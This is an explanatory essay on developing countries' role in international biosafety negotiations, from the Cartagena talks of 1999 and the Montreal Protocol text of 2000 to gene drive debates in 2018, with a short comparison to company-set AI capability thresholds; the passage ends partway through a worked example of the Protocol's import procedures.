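# Developing-country precaution in biosafety and synthetic biology, and what it implies for limits on AI

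## Biosafety rules, negotiating groups and AI thresholds: the basics

Biosafety, in international environmental law, means protecting the environment and human health from harm that genetically modified organisms might cause. Governments negotiate the main international rules on it under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 United Nations treaty, and developing countries have done much to shape those rules from the start. They have not always taken the same position. In February 1999 governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, to finish a treaty on moving modified organisms across borders, and African delegations were among the strongest supporters of precaution. Kenya, Togo and Zambia all stressed it in plenary, according to the *Summary report, 14–23 February 1999* (1999) of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks. In November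 2018 governments met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, and argued over a text on gene drives, which are genetic systems that can spread a trait through a wild population. The African Group, the bloc in which African states negotiate, opposed an option under which countries would refrain from releasing gene drives, according to the Bulletin's *Daily report for 18 November 2018* (2018).

Companies and governments are now debating similar limits for artificial intelligence, which would require a developer to add safeguards or stop when a system reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Developing countries have so far had little part in setting those levels. Based on the 1999 talks alone, one would probably expect the limits to be stricter if more of them took part, but based on the 2018 talks alone, one would expect them to be looser. The outcome depends largely on what a country wants when it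 asks for precaution and on the procedure through which it asks.

### Modified organisms and the treaties that cover them

A living modified organism (LMO) is a plant, animal or microbe with new genetic material introduced through modern biotechnology. It is the treaty term for most of what newspapers call GMOs. A kernel of modified maize is an LMO because a farmer can plant it, but cooking oil from the same maize is not. Elsa Tsioumani (2021), in *Biosafety*, uses the oil example to show the limit of what the treaty on LMOs covers.

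Gene drives fit poorly into this scheme. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so a trait can spread from a modest release through a whole population. A mosquito that carries a gene drive can also cross a border without anyone shipping it. Negotiators usually discuss gene drives under synthetic biology, the design or redesign of genetic material and organisms.

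The CBD aims to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably, and share fairly the benefits that come from genetic resources. Nearly every country has joined it, but the United States has not. The CBD has three protocols, each a treaty that a country has to join separately. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in January 2000, deals with LMOs that cross borders. Its best-known rule, advance informed agreement, requires an exporter to notify the importing country, and that country to agree, before the first shipment of an LMO meant for release into the environment. A 2010 supplement to the Cartagena Protocol deals with liability for damage. The Nagoya Protocol, also of 2010, deals with access to genetic resources and the sharing of benefits.

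According to Tsioumani, developing countries wanted the CBD to cover biotechnology because they sought rules for its safe use and a share of its earnings. Both aims help explain their later positions.

### Negotiating groups

Countries usually negotiate biosafety rules in groups. In the Cartagena negotiations, most developing countries, along with China, formed the Like-Minded Group, which sought strict rules. The Miami Group, made up of the farm exporters Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, opposed it. Three of those six were developing countries, so the developing world was already split in 1999, and the split followed farm exports more closely than income.

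The African Group works as a bloc within the UN system, and its members take turns speaking for it. On one day in November 2018, Cameroon, Malawi, South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya each spoke for the group on a different item. A group statement gives a common position, though not always the view of every African government. On the gene drive text that day, Egypt, the host country, spoke in favour of refraining from release, while South Africa, speaking for the group, opposed refraining.

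### Treaty articles, COP decisions and consensus

The articles of a treaty bind every country that has joined it. The CBD's governing body, the Conference of the Parties (COP), meets about every two years and adopts decisions. These are generally not binding unless the treaty provides otherwise, according to *Decision*, a glossary entry on InforMEA, the UN's portal for environmental treaties. *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025), a resolution by the Institute of International Law, a body of international lawyers, says that a COP decision may count as evidence of how the parties have agreed to read their treaty, and that a decision's legal effect can be settled only case by case.

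The verbs in a COP decision help show how binding it is. In 2024 the COP settled the terms of a fund into which companies that profit from genetic sequence data should pay. It "invited" governments to encourage the payments, and it invited countries outside the CBD on the same terms as members. Tsioumani and Rabitz (2025), in *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity*, treat the identical terms for non-members as a further sign that nobody took on a legal obligation. They use a scheme from political science that rates a rule by how binding it is, how precisely it is worded, and how much power a third party has to interpret and apply it. A moratorium under the CBD, an agreed halt until stated conditions are met, rests on a COP decision and so usually rates as weakly binding, however firm its wording.

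The COP also decides matters of substance by consensus, which came about partly by accident. Under rule 40(1) of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Conference of the Parties*, the parties would try for consensus on these matters and, as a last resort, vote by a two-thirds majority. But the whole paragraph is still in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed. The COP left it out when it adopted the rest of the rules, as its decision in the Convention's *Rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties* shows. The parties can therefore vote on procedure by simple majority, but they have no agreed way to vote on substance, so a text is adopted when no party objects.

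Consensus gives each party the power to hold up a text. A country that wants to halt a technology needs every other party to go along, while a country that opposes the halt can block it alone. Consensus therefore favours the status quo. Where there is no rule, it helps those who want none, and where a halt is already in place, it protects the halt from those who want to lift it. In 1999 the six exporters of the Miami Group blocked a package that most delegations supported. The United States, one of the six, could attend only as an observer without a vote because it had not joined the CBD. That made little difference in talks where nobody votes, especially with Canada, a full party, speaking for the group.

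### Weak and strong precaution

Nearly everyone in these negotiations says they favour precaution, but they mean different things by it. The standard text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, on which the Cartagena Protocol rests. It provides that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty shall ...". States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities".

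Principle 15 expresses precaution in its weak form. A government may act despite uncertainty but does not have to, so one that declined to regulate because regulation would cost too much could still claim to be following the principle.

Under the strong form, an activity waits until whoever wants to go ahead with it shows that it is safe. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 came close to this, according to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, by stating that where possible harms "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The usual modern example is the Wingspread statement of 1998, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew it up, and they came from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's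 *Precautionary Principles*. The best-known statement of strong precaution therefore did not come from the developing world.

Lawyers have argued over the strong form of the precautionary principle for two decades. The American scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected it, arguing that it "leads in no directions at all". He reasoned that every course, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids them all. Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replied that the burden of proof is useful because it requires firms to investigate the dangers of their products.

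Sunstein's objection is strongest where inaction also harms people. Some African countries are considering gene drives against insect-borne diseases, as Tsioumani and Rabitz note, and a government whose country suffers heavily from malaria cannot treat "no release" as the safe choice. Sachs's argument is stronger where only the producer can discover the danger, and where waiting does the public little harm.

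The distinction also makes the contrast between 1999 and 2018 look less like a reversal. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher set out the developing countries' demands in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations* in 1999, when he chaired the African group of delegates. He protested in particular against the deletion of a draft clause that allowed an importing country to prohibit an LMO without full scientific certainty. In his view, the clause expressed "the essence of the Precautionary Principle". It was weak precaution because it permitted a ban without requiring one, although the Like-Minded Group wanted a much more demanding treaty around it. In 2018 the African Group rejected the stronger wording "refrain from" for gene drive releases, but the text it backed still called for a precautionary approach, with case-by-case assessment. Both the 1999 clause and the 2018 text would have left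 the decision to individual governments. The African Group's allies in 2018 included Canada and Argentina, which had opposed it in 1999.

### AI capability thresholds

An AI capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which safeguards, a pause or a ban is meant to apply. For example, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has safeguards that reduce the risk enough. At the next level, "Critical", safeguards must be in place even during development.

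A threshold of this kind combines the two forms of precaution. A developer can proceed without proving anything until its model reaches the threshold, and must then show that its safeguards are good enough. Sometimes nobody can establish whether a model has reached it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definite evidence that it had reached that level. This is close to the reasoning of Principle 15, except that the company applied it to itself.

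The companies that build the models mostly set these thresholds themselves. OpenAI wrote the definition of "High", runs or commissions the tests, and judges the results. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own thresholds. None had its headquarters in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

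Legislators have so far mostly avoided setting capability thresholds themselves. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds, but lets them choose the levels. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, which is only a proxy for capability. No treaty sets a capability threshold, so there is no equivalent of the COP in which a developing country could delay one or demand a lower one.

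### Strictness, coverage and effect

"Stricter" can mean several things, so it helps to separate a rule's strictness, coverage and effect. Strictness is how demanding the rule's text is. For an AI threshold, that means how low the level is set and how much developers must do once they reach it. Coverage is whether the rule binds the countries that make the technology. Effect is whether it changed what anyone developed or released.

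Suppose that forty countries sign a treaty banning the release of any modified salmon until ten years of trials have shown it to be harmless. None of the forty has a company that breeds such fish. The only two countries that have such companies don't sign, and their firms start selling as planned. The treaty is strong precaution in almost pure form, so it is very strict, but its coverage is nil because it binds no breeders. It also has no effect, unless the forty countries buy so much salmon that the breeders would rather run the trials than lose those customers.

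That exception matters because importing countries without laboratories of their own can sometimes influence producers by refusing to buy their products. Non-binding texts can have a similar effect if companies or their funders choose to treat them as binding. Effect is the hardest of the measures to establish because it requires estimating what people would have done without the rule. For example, gene drives were still under development when Tsioumani and Rabitz published their article in December 2025. If nobody had released one by then, unfinished laboratory work may explain that as well as any COP decision does.

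## From the Rio convention to the failed talks in Cartagena, 1992 to 1999

### How the convention came to cover biosafety

When governments signed the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, farmers did not yet grow genetically modified crops on a commercial scale. Article 19(3) of the treaty nonetheless requires the parties to consider whether they need a protocol on the safe transit and use of living modified organisms (LMOs) that may harm biodiversity, and what form it should take. The clause specifically mentions advance informed agreement. In *The Biosafety Protocol*, Pomerance (2000), who had overseen American strategy in the talks as a State Department official, thought that this wording made negotiations almost certain, and he regretted the result.

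Developing countries did not initially oppose biotechnology. At the Rio summit, governments also adopted Agenda 21, a non-binding plan for development and the environment. In *International Biosafety*, the ecologist Philip Regal, a critic of the industry, complained that biotechnology's promoters had written into the plan $20 billion a year of biotechnology investment in the Third World, and had persuaded poorer governments that the technology would relieve their economic problems. But *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner 2000) explains that most countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America lacked the scientists and regulators to judge the products, and hoped an international agreement would bring legal, financial and technical help. The European Union had regulated the release of genetically modified organisms since 1990, and several of its members sympathised with the developing countries.

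Article 19(3) obliged the parties only to consider a protocol, and they argued for more than two years over whether they needed one. The United States thought they did not. According to Pomerance, it argued that ten years of experience with modified organisms had revealed no significant threat to the environment, and suggested that the convention's money and attention should go first to invasive species. At a meeting of experts in Madrid in July 1995, most delegations favoured a protocol. The delegations agreed unanimously that international rules should cover cross-border movements, risk assessment, advance informed agreement and releases in centres of origin, the regions where farmers first domesticated a crop and where its wild relatives often still grow. Liability and socio-economic considerations had only partial support.

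At its second meeting, in Jakarta in November 1995, the COP decided to negotiate a protocol. Peru wanted a moratorium on all cross-border transfers of LMOs, while Japan suggested looking at voluntary guidelines. The main argument was about scope, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 November 1995* (1995). Northern delegations wanted a protocol on the "transboundary transfer" of LMOs, which would not cover domestic use. Southern delegations wanted one on their "safe transfer, handling and use". A small group put both phrases into one sentence and added that the protocol would focus "specifically" on movements across borders.

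In *UN Biodiversity Treaty members deal with biosafety and IPRs*, written for the campaign organisation Third World Network, Chee called the decision "a major victory for the South". Developing countries had won the negotiation they had sought since 1992, but the terms were mixed. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's decision, *Consideration of the Need for and Modalities of a Protocol*, negotiators had to take the precautionary approach of Principle 15 into account, but they also had to avoid overriding any other international legal instrument and minimise unnecessary harm to biotechnology research. Liability and socio-economic considerations were listed for consideration, behind the priorities everyone had agreed on in Madrid. Both sides could therefore go into the talks claiming that the mandate supported them.

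### The working group and the blocs

The COP gave the drafting to a working group open to all governments, under the Danish official Veit Koester, and asked it to try to finish in 1998. At its first session, in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 1996, governments mostly listed what they wanted. They did not have a consolidated draft to negotiate from until the third session, in October 1997. At the end of the fifth session, in August 1998, the draft had 40 articles, 13 entirely in brackets. By then the COP had moved the deadline to early 1999.

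Trade in modified crops had meanwhile outpaced the negotiations. Falkner cites an industry estimate that farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of these crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999. The talks had begun as an effort to prepare poor countries for a future technology, but they were now about the existing grain trade. They also divided the rich countries, because European consumers were turning against modified food while the United States was exporting more of it. The Miami Group formed at a meeting in Miami in the summer of 1998. Pomerance considered this the most important strategic development in the talks. He thought environment officials had dominated the early sessions, before governments had worked out what their positions would mean for farm trade.

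The most prominent voice on the other side was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, who ran Ethiopia's Environmental Protection Authority. He sat on the working group's bureau, chaired the African delegates and spoke for the whole Like-Minded Group, which gave African positions unusual weight among more than a hundred countries. He argued from the text, clause by clause, and his account of the Cartagena draft contains 33 numbered objections to positions of the Miami Group and the EU. Some are as detailed as the complaint that the draft entitled importers to only one existing risk assessment when all earlier ones might help. The amendment that Ethiopia put forward for the Like-Minded Group on the last night in Cartagena also started from Africa's preferred wording.

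### What importers and exporters were afraid of

One of developing countries' three main worries was crop diversity. Many food crops come from the tropics, so a modified variety planted there is more likely to grow near wild relatives it can cross with. Their opponents found this argument the hardest to dismiss, because the parties had jointly acknowledged in Jakarta that they lacked experience with living modified organisms in centres of origin.

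Developing countries also worried that their administrations could not cope. Under one clause, an importer could let a shipment go ahead without written consent, and many developing countries feared that a clerical error would let in a product nobody had assessed. They won a related point when delegates removed wording that would have allowed an exporter to proceed if no answer came in time. The draft stated that silence did not amount to consent. The United States replied that a protocol would do little to help a country police porous borders, and that running a permit system for all modified products would take up the time of the same few officials. That objection has some force against a very broad system, but not against the rule on silence, which requires no extra work from an overstretched ministry.

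Developing countries also feared that companies would use them as a testing ground. Campaigners pointed to the FlavrSavr, a modified tomato that companies had reportedly tested in Latin American fields without the authorities' knowledge or consent. GMWatch's *Biosafety protocol briefing* (2001) repeats the story two years after the Cartagena meeting. Because the briefing is a campaign source and presents the tests only as reported, it is better evidence of what people feared than of what companies did.

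The exporters feared that governments would use environmental arguments to keep out competing crops. They wanted import decisions to rest on scientific evidence of risk, as World Trade Organization (WTO) rules already required. They suspected Europe at least as much as the developing world, and Washington had long argued that the EU's approval system violated WTO rules.

### Five points in dispute

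The hardest question was whether advance informed agreement should apply to bulk commodities, meaning grain intended for food, animal feed or processing. GRAIN's campaign article *Trade Rush Supersedes Biodiversity* (1999) put commodities at about 90 per cent of trade in LMOs, so a rule covering only planting seed would miss most of that trade. The Like-Minded Group argued that grain can spill, and that a farmer can plant it whatever the label says. Third World Network quoted Egziabher as saying, "A seed is a seed." The Miami Group accepted the procedure for seeds and for animals meant for release, but not for food. Pomerance warned that each grain shipment might need a permit, which could delay food supplies, and that developing countries would face the same burden once they became exporters.

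Egziabher described a milder position than Pomerance did. He said the group wanted the procedure for the first shipment of every LMO and would let each importing country exempt commodities. The two descriptions differ partly because the group also wanted to keep a clause allowing an importer to demand the procedure again for later shipments. The EU proposed leaving the question to the first meeting of the Protocol's parties.

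Delegates disagreed about where precaution should appear in the treaty. Many wanted it in the operative articles on import decisions and risk assessment, where an importer could rely on it. Others wanted it only in the preamble. The Miami Group wanted to weaken the preamble as well, by having the parties "note" the precautionary approach instead of "reaffirming" it. Some delegates objected that international law had no agreed definition of precaution, and that subjective readings could cause economic damage. The EU's position is less clear. Pomerance described the EU as the force behind wording that would let a country restrict trade without a scientific basis. Yet on the final night the EU offered to delete Article 8(7), the clause on prohibiting an import without full scientific certainty, and to keep precaution in the treaty's objective.

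Socio-economic considerations are effects on people's livelihoods rather than on nature or health. A cheap modified crop might ruin small farmers who grow a competing one. Many developing countries wanted importers to be able to weigh such effects, and Egziabher also wanted richer countries to be obliged to help repair damage to developing countries' commodity markets. Developed countries replied that these effects were difficult to quantify, varied from country to country and belonged in domestic policy. The Miami Group would have let importers consider them when managing a risk but not when assessing it. The draft allowed importers to consider them, as long as their decisions respected their other international obligations.

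Liability concerned who would pay if an LMO caused damage after crossing a border. Egziabher wanted strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove fault. Few delegations thought they could write such rules in time, so they argued over how firmly to promise them. Developing countries rejected wording that merely called for further study, since it could postpone the matter forever. Others answered that victims could already sue under national law. The draft called for a process that would try to finish within four years. According to Egziabher, the Miami Group wanted only to discuss "whether and how" to set up a regime, and the EU wanted a softer commitment than the draft's. He put this down to self-interest, as both saw themselves as future exporters.

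The last dispute was over trade law. The Miami Group wanted a savings clause, a provision stating that the new treaty would not change rights under existing agreements, above all the WTO's. With such a clause, an exporter could still bring a WTO case if an importer refused its grain. The draft had one, Article 31, with an exception for serious damage to biodiversity. The Miami Group wanted to remove the exception, while many developing countries wanted to remove the whole article. The EU agreed with the developing countries and proposed replacing the article with a line in the preamble on treating trade and environmental obligations as mutually supportive.

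Europe was closest to the Like-Minded Group on trade law, which affected its own import rules, and closest to the exporters on liability, which might cost its companies money. Egziabher complained that Europe had behaved more like a bystander than an ally.

### Ten days in Cartagena

More than 600 people, including delegates from 138 governments, came to Cartagena for the working group's last session, which opened on 14 February 1999. Thirty articles were unresolved. The working group was to finish within a week, and an extraordinary meeting of the COP was to adopt the treaty on 22 and 23 February. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that on the second day some delegates were already repeating that they would rather have no protocol than a bad one.

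Small groups worked on single issues until Wednesday 17 February and settled none of the main ones. Koester then passed everything to a group of invited negotiators, and on Thursday he issued his own text, which removed the brackets by choosing among the options. It excluded commodities, human medicines and most LMOs for use in laboratories and factories from advance informed agreement, but kept the disputed clause on scientific certainty and the exception in the savings clause. Egziabher wrote that individuals from European delegations had helped Koester draft the text, and that Koester presented it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

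The negotiators argued over the text through Friday night. On Saturday Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, convened an even smaller group with representatives of the Like-Minded Group, the Miami Group, the EU and Japan. Most delegations were excluded, and many resented it. On Monday 22 February, after Koester had urged delegates to treat the text as a package and told them they could record reservations, the working group agreed to send it to the COP. More than 50 countries then expressed reservations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Report of the Sixth Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group* (1999). Mauritius protested that the text had been thrust down delegates' throats. The critics included most of the developing countries that spoke, as well as Norway, Japan, and two Miami Group members, Canada and Chile. The EU came closest to accepting the text, though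 even the European Commission voiced concern.

That same Monday the COP elected Mayr president of its extraordinary meeting, and he tried a new format, seating ten spokespersons at a table with two advisers each. By the final hours other delegations had crowded into the room to watch. The Like-Minded Group had four of the ten seats, and the Miami Group had two, one for its richer members and one for its developing ones. The EU, Central and Eastern Europe, and Central America with the Caribbean had one each. A new Compromise Group of Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland had the last.

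Late on Tuesday the EU offered a package that accepted the chair's text, replaced the savings clause with the line in the preamble, and left commodities to the first meeting of the parties. In exchange, the EU gave up Article 8(7) and a clause that could make the country of origin pay to dispose of illegal shipments. The Like-Minded Group supported the package with an amendment, and so did the Central and Eastern Europeans and the Compromise Group, but the Miami Group rejected it.

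*Global GMO talks fail* (1999), in the British magazine Farmers Weekly, found the refusal odd because the draft text already excluded agricultural commodities. But the EU's package would have reopened that exclusion at a later meeting, and the exporters also stood to lose the savings clause.

The final plenary opened at 3:15 on Wednesday morning. Canada, speaking for the Miami Group, proposed suspending the meeting. Before the parties agreed, Ethiopia put forward its amendment on commodities and asked for a record of the Like-Minded Group's other concerns, including precaution. The group had supported the EU package because it was willing to accept a much less strict text than it wanted in order to get a treaty that exporters might join.

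### How six countries stopped the treaty

Campaigners described the result as six countries defeating 130. About 130 governments were outside the Miami Group, although they had not all wanted the same treaty two days earlier. GRAIN gives 130 as the size of the Like-Minded Group, which is too high, since only 138 governments attended, including those of the EU and the Compromise Group. GRAIN also lists Brazil in the Miami Group in place of Uruguay.

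The talks required consensus, so the majority could not adopt the package on its own. A vote might not have helped much anyway, because a protocol on trade in modified crops would have covered very little of the selling side without the main exporters. The negotiators' mandate was also to aim for the largest possible number of ratifications. The Miami Group could accept failure, because grain would continue to move under WTO rules. Pomerance stated the American view openly: "no agreement is preferable to a bad agreement."

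The United States could take this position even though it could not have joined the Protocol. Resistance in Congress had kept it out of the CBD, but, as Falkner explains, other governments admitted its observers to the informal negotiations because it dominated agricultural biotechnology and played a leading role among the exporters. The American government and industry had both concluded that they would have more influence inside the talks than they had in 1992, when Washington rejected the convention outright. They also had a direct interest in the text, since American exporters would have to meet the import rules of any country that joined.

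Many developing countries wanted to prohibit trade in LMOs between parties and non-parties, which would have forced the United States to choose between joining and losing customers. Egziabher thought loosely regulated trade with non-parties would be the treaty's "Trojan Horse". Other delegations called a ban unrealistic and warned of legal challenges at the WTO, and the proposal was dropped.

Negotiators from the two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about what it meant. Egziabher wrote that the Miami Group wanted no regulation at all, which is an overstatement, since the group had accepted consent for seeds. He concluded, "All agreed, all compromised, but for one small group of countries." Pomerance wrote that too many countries held fundamentally different views and that the meeting had come too early. The reservations of 22 February support Pomerance, because delegations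 from every bloc disliked the chair's text. The support for the EU package the following night favours Egziabher, because by then all the groups except the Miami Group had found something they could accept.

The parties named the unfinished treaty the Cartagena Protocol and agreed to resume talks by May 2000. During 1999 the exporters turned to the WTO as a more favourable forum. Canada, with Japan, proposed a WTO working group on biotechnology, and the United States asked for new WTO rules on trade in modified products. Developing countries objected strongly, because the WTO's purpose was to open markets and the CBD's was to protect biodiversity. At the WTO's ministerial conference in Seattle late that year, the EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, agreed with the United States to set up such a group, and EU ministers rebuked him for it. The conference collapsed, which left biosafety with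 the CBD.

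## The Montreal agreement of January 2000 and how it works

### Between Cartagena and Montreal

The six exporters of the Miami Group blocked the treaty at Cartagena in February 1999 and took most of the public blame. Juan Mayr, who presided over the talks, later called their refusal a blessing in disguise in *From Negotiation to Implementation*, a collection of essays from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity that came out when the Protocol entered into force in 2003. In his account, the failure led journalists and campaigners to ask harder questions about modified crops. Monsanto then announced that it would hold back its sterile "terminator" seed, Japan began labelling modified products, and Gerber promised to keep modified ingredients out of its baby food. Mayr described these events as a domino effect of Cartagena, which gives the meeting too much credit, since European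 shoppers were already turning against modified food before it.

The change in the market still mattered to the exporters. Pomerance wrote after Montreal that importers and food manufacturers were responding more to consumers than to rules. He hoped a limited treaty would in time persuade officials and consumers, even in Europe, that the products were safe. Exporters who shared that hope had a reason to want an agreement. The exporters had also lost their alternative forum when the WTO conference in Seattle collapsed.

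Mayr meanwhile changed how the groups negotiated. He met their spokespersons in Montreal in July 1999 and again in Vienna in September, where the five groups sat at one table and drew coloured balls from a bag to decide who spoke first. In Vienna they agreed on basic concepts for commodities and for the relationship with trade law, but not on the details. In December Mayr circulated an informal draft that proposed a separate procedure for commodities and moved the question of trade law into the preamble, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, an article-by-article history of the drafting. The treaty adopted both changes.

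The talks resumed in Montreal on 24 January 2000. Delegates from 133 governments and more than thirty ministers attended, while protesters stayed outside day and night in the cold. The last dispute was about the paperwork that must travel with grain, which surprised delegates who had expected to end on precaution or trade law. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) sensibly attributes this to the immediate cost of the paperwork, whereas each side could later read the wording on precaution and trade in its own way. The delegates adopted the Protocol at 4:50 on the morning of 29 January.

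### Who gained what on the five disputed points

The Miami Group won the main point on commodities. Advance informed agreement covers only LMOs meant for release, such as seed for planting or fish for stocking. Grain for food, animal feed or processing has its own lighter procedure in Article 11. The Like-Minded Group did get that procedure to include a duty on producing countries to publish their approvals, a special route for countries without biosafety laws, and a precaution clause. The group had also worried that the lighter procedure would let an importer's silence count as consent, and some delegates replied that certain national laws allow that. The compromise was that silence means neither consent nor refusal unless the importing country specifies otherwise.

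The rules on grain shipping documents were a partial gain for importers. Under Article 18, the documents must state that a shipment "may contain" LMOs and that these are not intended for release into the environment. The parties put off the details, including whether the documents must identify the particular LMOs, until two years after the Protocol entered into force. Pomerance counted the delay as a gain for exporters because it allowed time for a market solution.

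The developing countries did better on precaution. The Miami Group argued that mentions in the preamble, the objective and the annex on risk assessment were enough. The Like-Minded Group refused to accept a mention in the preamble alone, and this time the EU, the Central and Eastern Europeans and the Compromise Group all supported a clause in the article on import decisions. The drafters considered two versions of the clause. The first recognised that importers may have to act to limit harm even without scientific certainty, and the second provided only that a lack of certainty would not prevent them from deciding. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the first had prevailed, but the adopted text follows the second.

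Article 10.6 provides that a lack of scientific certainty about an LMO's possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate". Article 11.8 repeats the rule for grain. Both clauses are a weak form of precaution but fairly generous to the importer. WTO rules also let a government restrict imports when the evidence is insufficient, but only provisionally. The Montreal negotiators deleted a draft passage on reviewing precautionary decisions when new scientific evidence emerged, so Article 10.6 sets no date by which an importer has to reconsider a ban.

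The negotiators deliberately wrote a compromise on trade law that favoured neither side. Most delegates rejected the draft's savings clause because they thought it would place the Protocol below trade agreements. A group under Philemon Yang of Cameroon moved the issue into the preamble, borrowing language from the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. One paragraph provides that trade and environment agreements should support each other. Another, which the exporters wanted, emphasises that the Protocol does not change any party's rights and obligations under existing agreements. The next, which the EU and the developing countries wanted, adds that this is "not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

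Pomerance presented the outcome as a savings clause and did not mention the sentence on subordination. Richard Ballhorn, a Canadian foreign ministry official, gave a fuller account in the Secretariat's collection. He accepted that the Protocol was neither below nor above trade agreements. But its own dispute procedure ends in conciliation, and nothing in it stops an exporter from going to the WTO, so he expected that in practice an exporting country that belonged to both systems would prefer the WTO. If he was right, trade lawyers would often decide what the balanced preamble meant, whatever the drafters intended.

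Exporters got most of what they wanted on socio-economic considerations. Article 26 lets importers take these into account, but only those "arising from the impact" of LMOs on biodiversity, and only consistently with other international obligations. If modified maize crosses with the local varieties that a farming community depends on, the community's loss clearly counts, but a loss caused only by cheap modified maize driving down prices is hard to fit into the article. Egziabher called the article "very weak" and blamed pressure from industrialised countries, though he also argued that no international law stopped a poor country from making a rigorous assessment of its own. Importers did make a small gain in Montreal, where negotiators extended Article 26 to decisions under domestic laws that implement the Protocol, so a country can apply it to grain as well as seed.

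On liability the parties agreed only to start a process at their first meeting and to try to finish it within four years.

Both sides did better than they would have under the package the EU proposed on the last night in Cartagena. The final treaty includes the two clauses the EU had offered to give up, on precaution and on illegal shipments. Under the latter, Article 25, a country that receives an illegal shipment may ask the country of origin to remove or destroy it at its own expense. The exporters won a permanent exemption for commodities from advance informed agreement and an explicit statement that their existing trade rights stood. Ballhorn, whose group had blocked the earlier text, argued that doing so had given everyone a second chance. His group had an interest in that view, but the final treaty supports it, at least on precaution.

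### What the Protocol leaves out

Article 5 excludes medicines for humans if another international agreement or organisation deals with them. The Like-Minded Group wanted these medicines inside the Protocol, and the most it would concede during the talks was to let the parties decide later. The exporters replied that medicines generally do not threaten biodiversity. Other delegates worried about new products, such as gene therapies, for which no international standards existed. The wording partly addresses that concern, because the Protocol still covers medicines that no other agreement or organisation deals with. It also covers modified vaccines for livestock.

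Article 6 exempts LMOs in transit and those for "contained use" from advance informed agreement, though the Protocol still applies to both. Contained use means work in a laboratory or other closed facility that effectively limits contact with the outside environment. A transit country may regulate what crosses its territory, and an importing country may set its own standards for contained use. Egziabher thought the contained-use exemption was riskier in the tropics, because a microbe that works best at high temperatures would probably die in a northern winter if it escaped from a factory but might survive indefinitely in a hot country. He advised developing countries to accept as "contained" only laboratories from which escape was impossible, which Article 6 allows.

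The African Group also failed to get the broad objective it had proposed in the early sessions. That objective would have protected animal health and people's social and economic welfare along with biodiversity, and would have covered the products of LMOs as well as the organisms themselves. The Cartagena draft's objective included none of this. The parts of the African drafts that survived were mostly in the framing. The preamble acknowledges that many developing countries have limited means to cope with the risks. Article 2 requires every party to pass the laws it needs to carry out the treaty, and lets it protect biodiversity more strictly than the Protocol does if it respects its other international obligations. According to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, each of these passages goes back at least partly to an African proposal.

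### One cargo of seed, one cargo of grain

Suppose a company in Brazil, which is a party to the Protocol, sells maize seed with a gene for insect resistance to a buyer in a small developing country. That country has joined the Protocol but has no biosafety law. A Brazilian trader also ships grain of the same maize to the same country for chicken feed. Neither product has entered the country before. The steps below follow the treaty text in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000).

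The rules for seed and grain differ before shipment. For the seed, Brazil must write to the importing country's biosafety authority or make the company do so. The notification has to describe the maize, the modification and the intended use, and include any existing risk assessment. Brazilian law must also require the information to be accurate. For the grain, nobody has to write to the importing country about the shipment. Brazil had to post its approval on the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online exchange that all parties share, within fifteen days of approving the maize for its own market. The importing country's officials have to notice the posting and work out that the maize might be shipped to them. If they have no access to the Clearing-House, they can arrange in advance to receive the information on paper.

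Suppose the seed notification arrives on 1 March. The authority has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge it. The acknowledgement must give the date of receipt, whether the notification looks complete, and which procedure the country will follow. A country with its own biosafety rules may use them if they are consistent with the Protocol. This country has none, so it follows Article 10. By 30 May the authority must also tell the company whether the seed has to wait for written consent or may come in after at least another 90 days if the authority sends no further word.

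Silence counts as consent only if the importer has agreed to this in writing beforehand, perhaps for a product it considers harmless. Otherwise, the seed stays in Brazil if the officials miss the May deadline.

If the authority requires written consent, it has 270 days from receipt, until 26 November, to decide. It can approve the seed, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information or extend the deadline by a fixed period. Days spent waiting for requested information don't count, so if the company takes 60 days to answer, the deadline moves to 25 January. The authority must give reasons for any response except unconditional approval.

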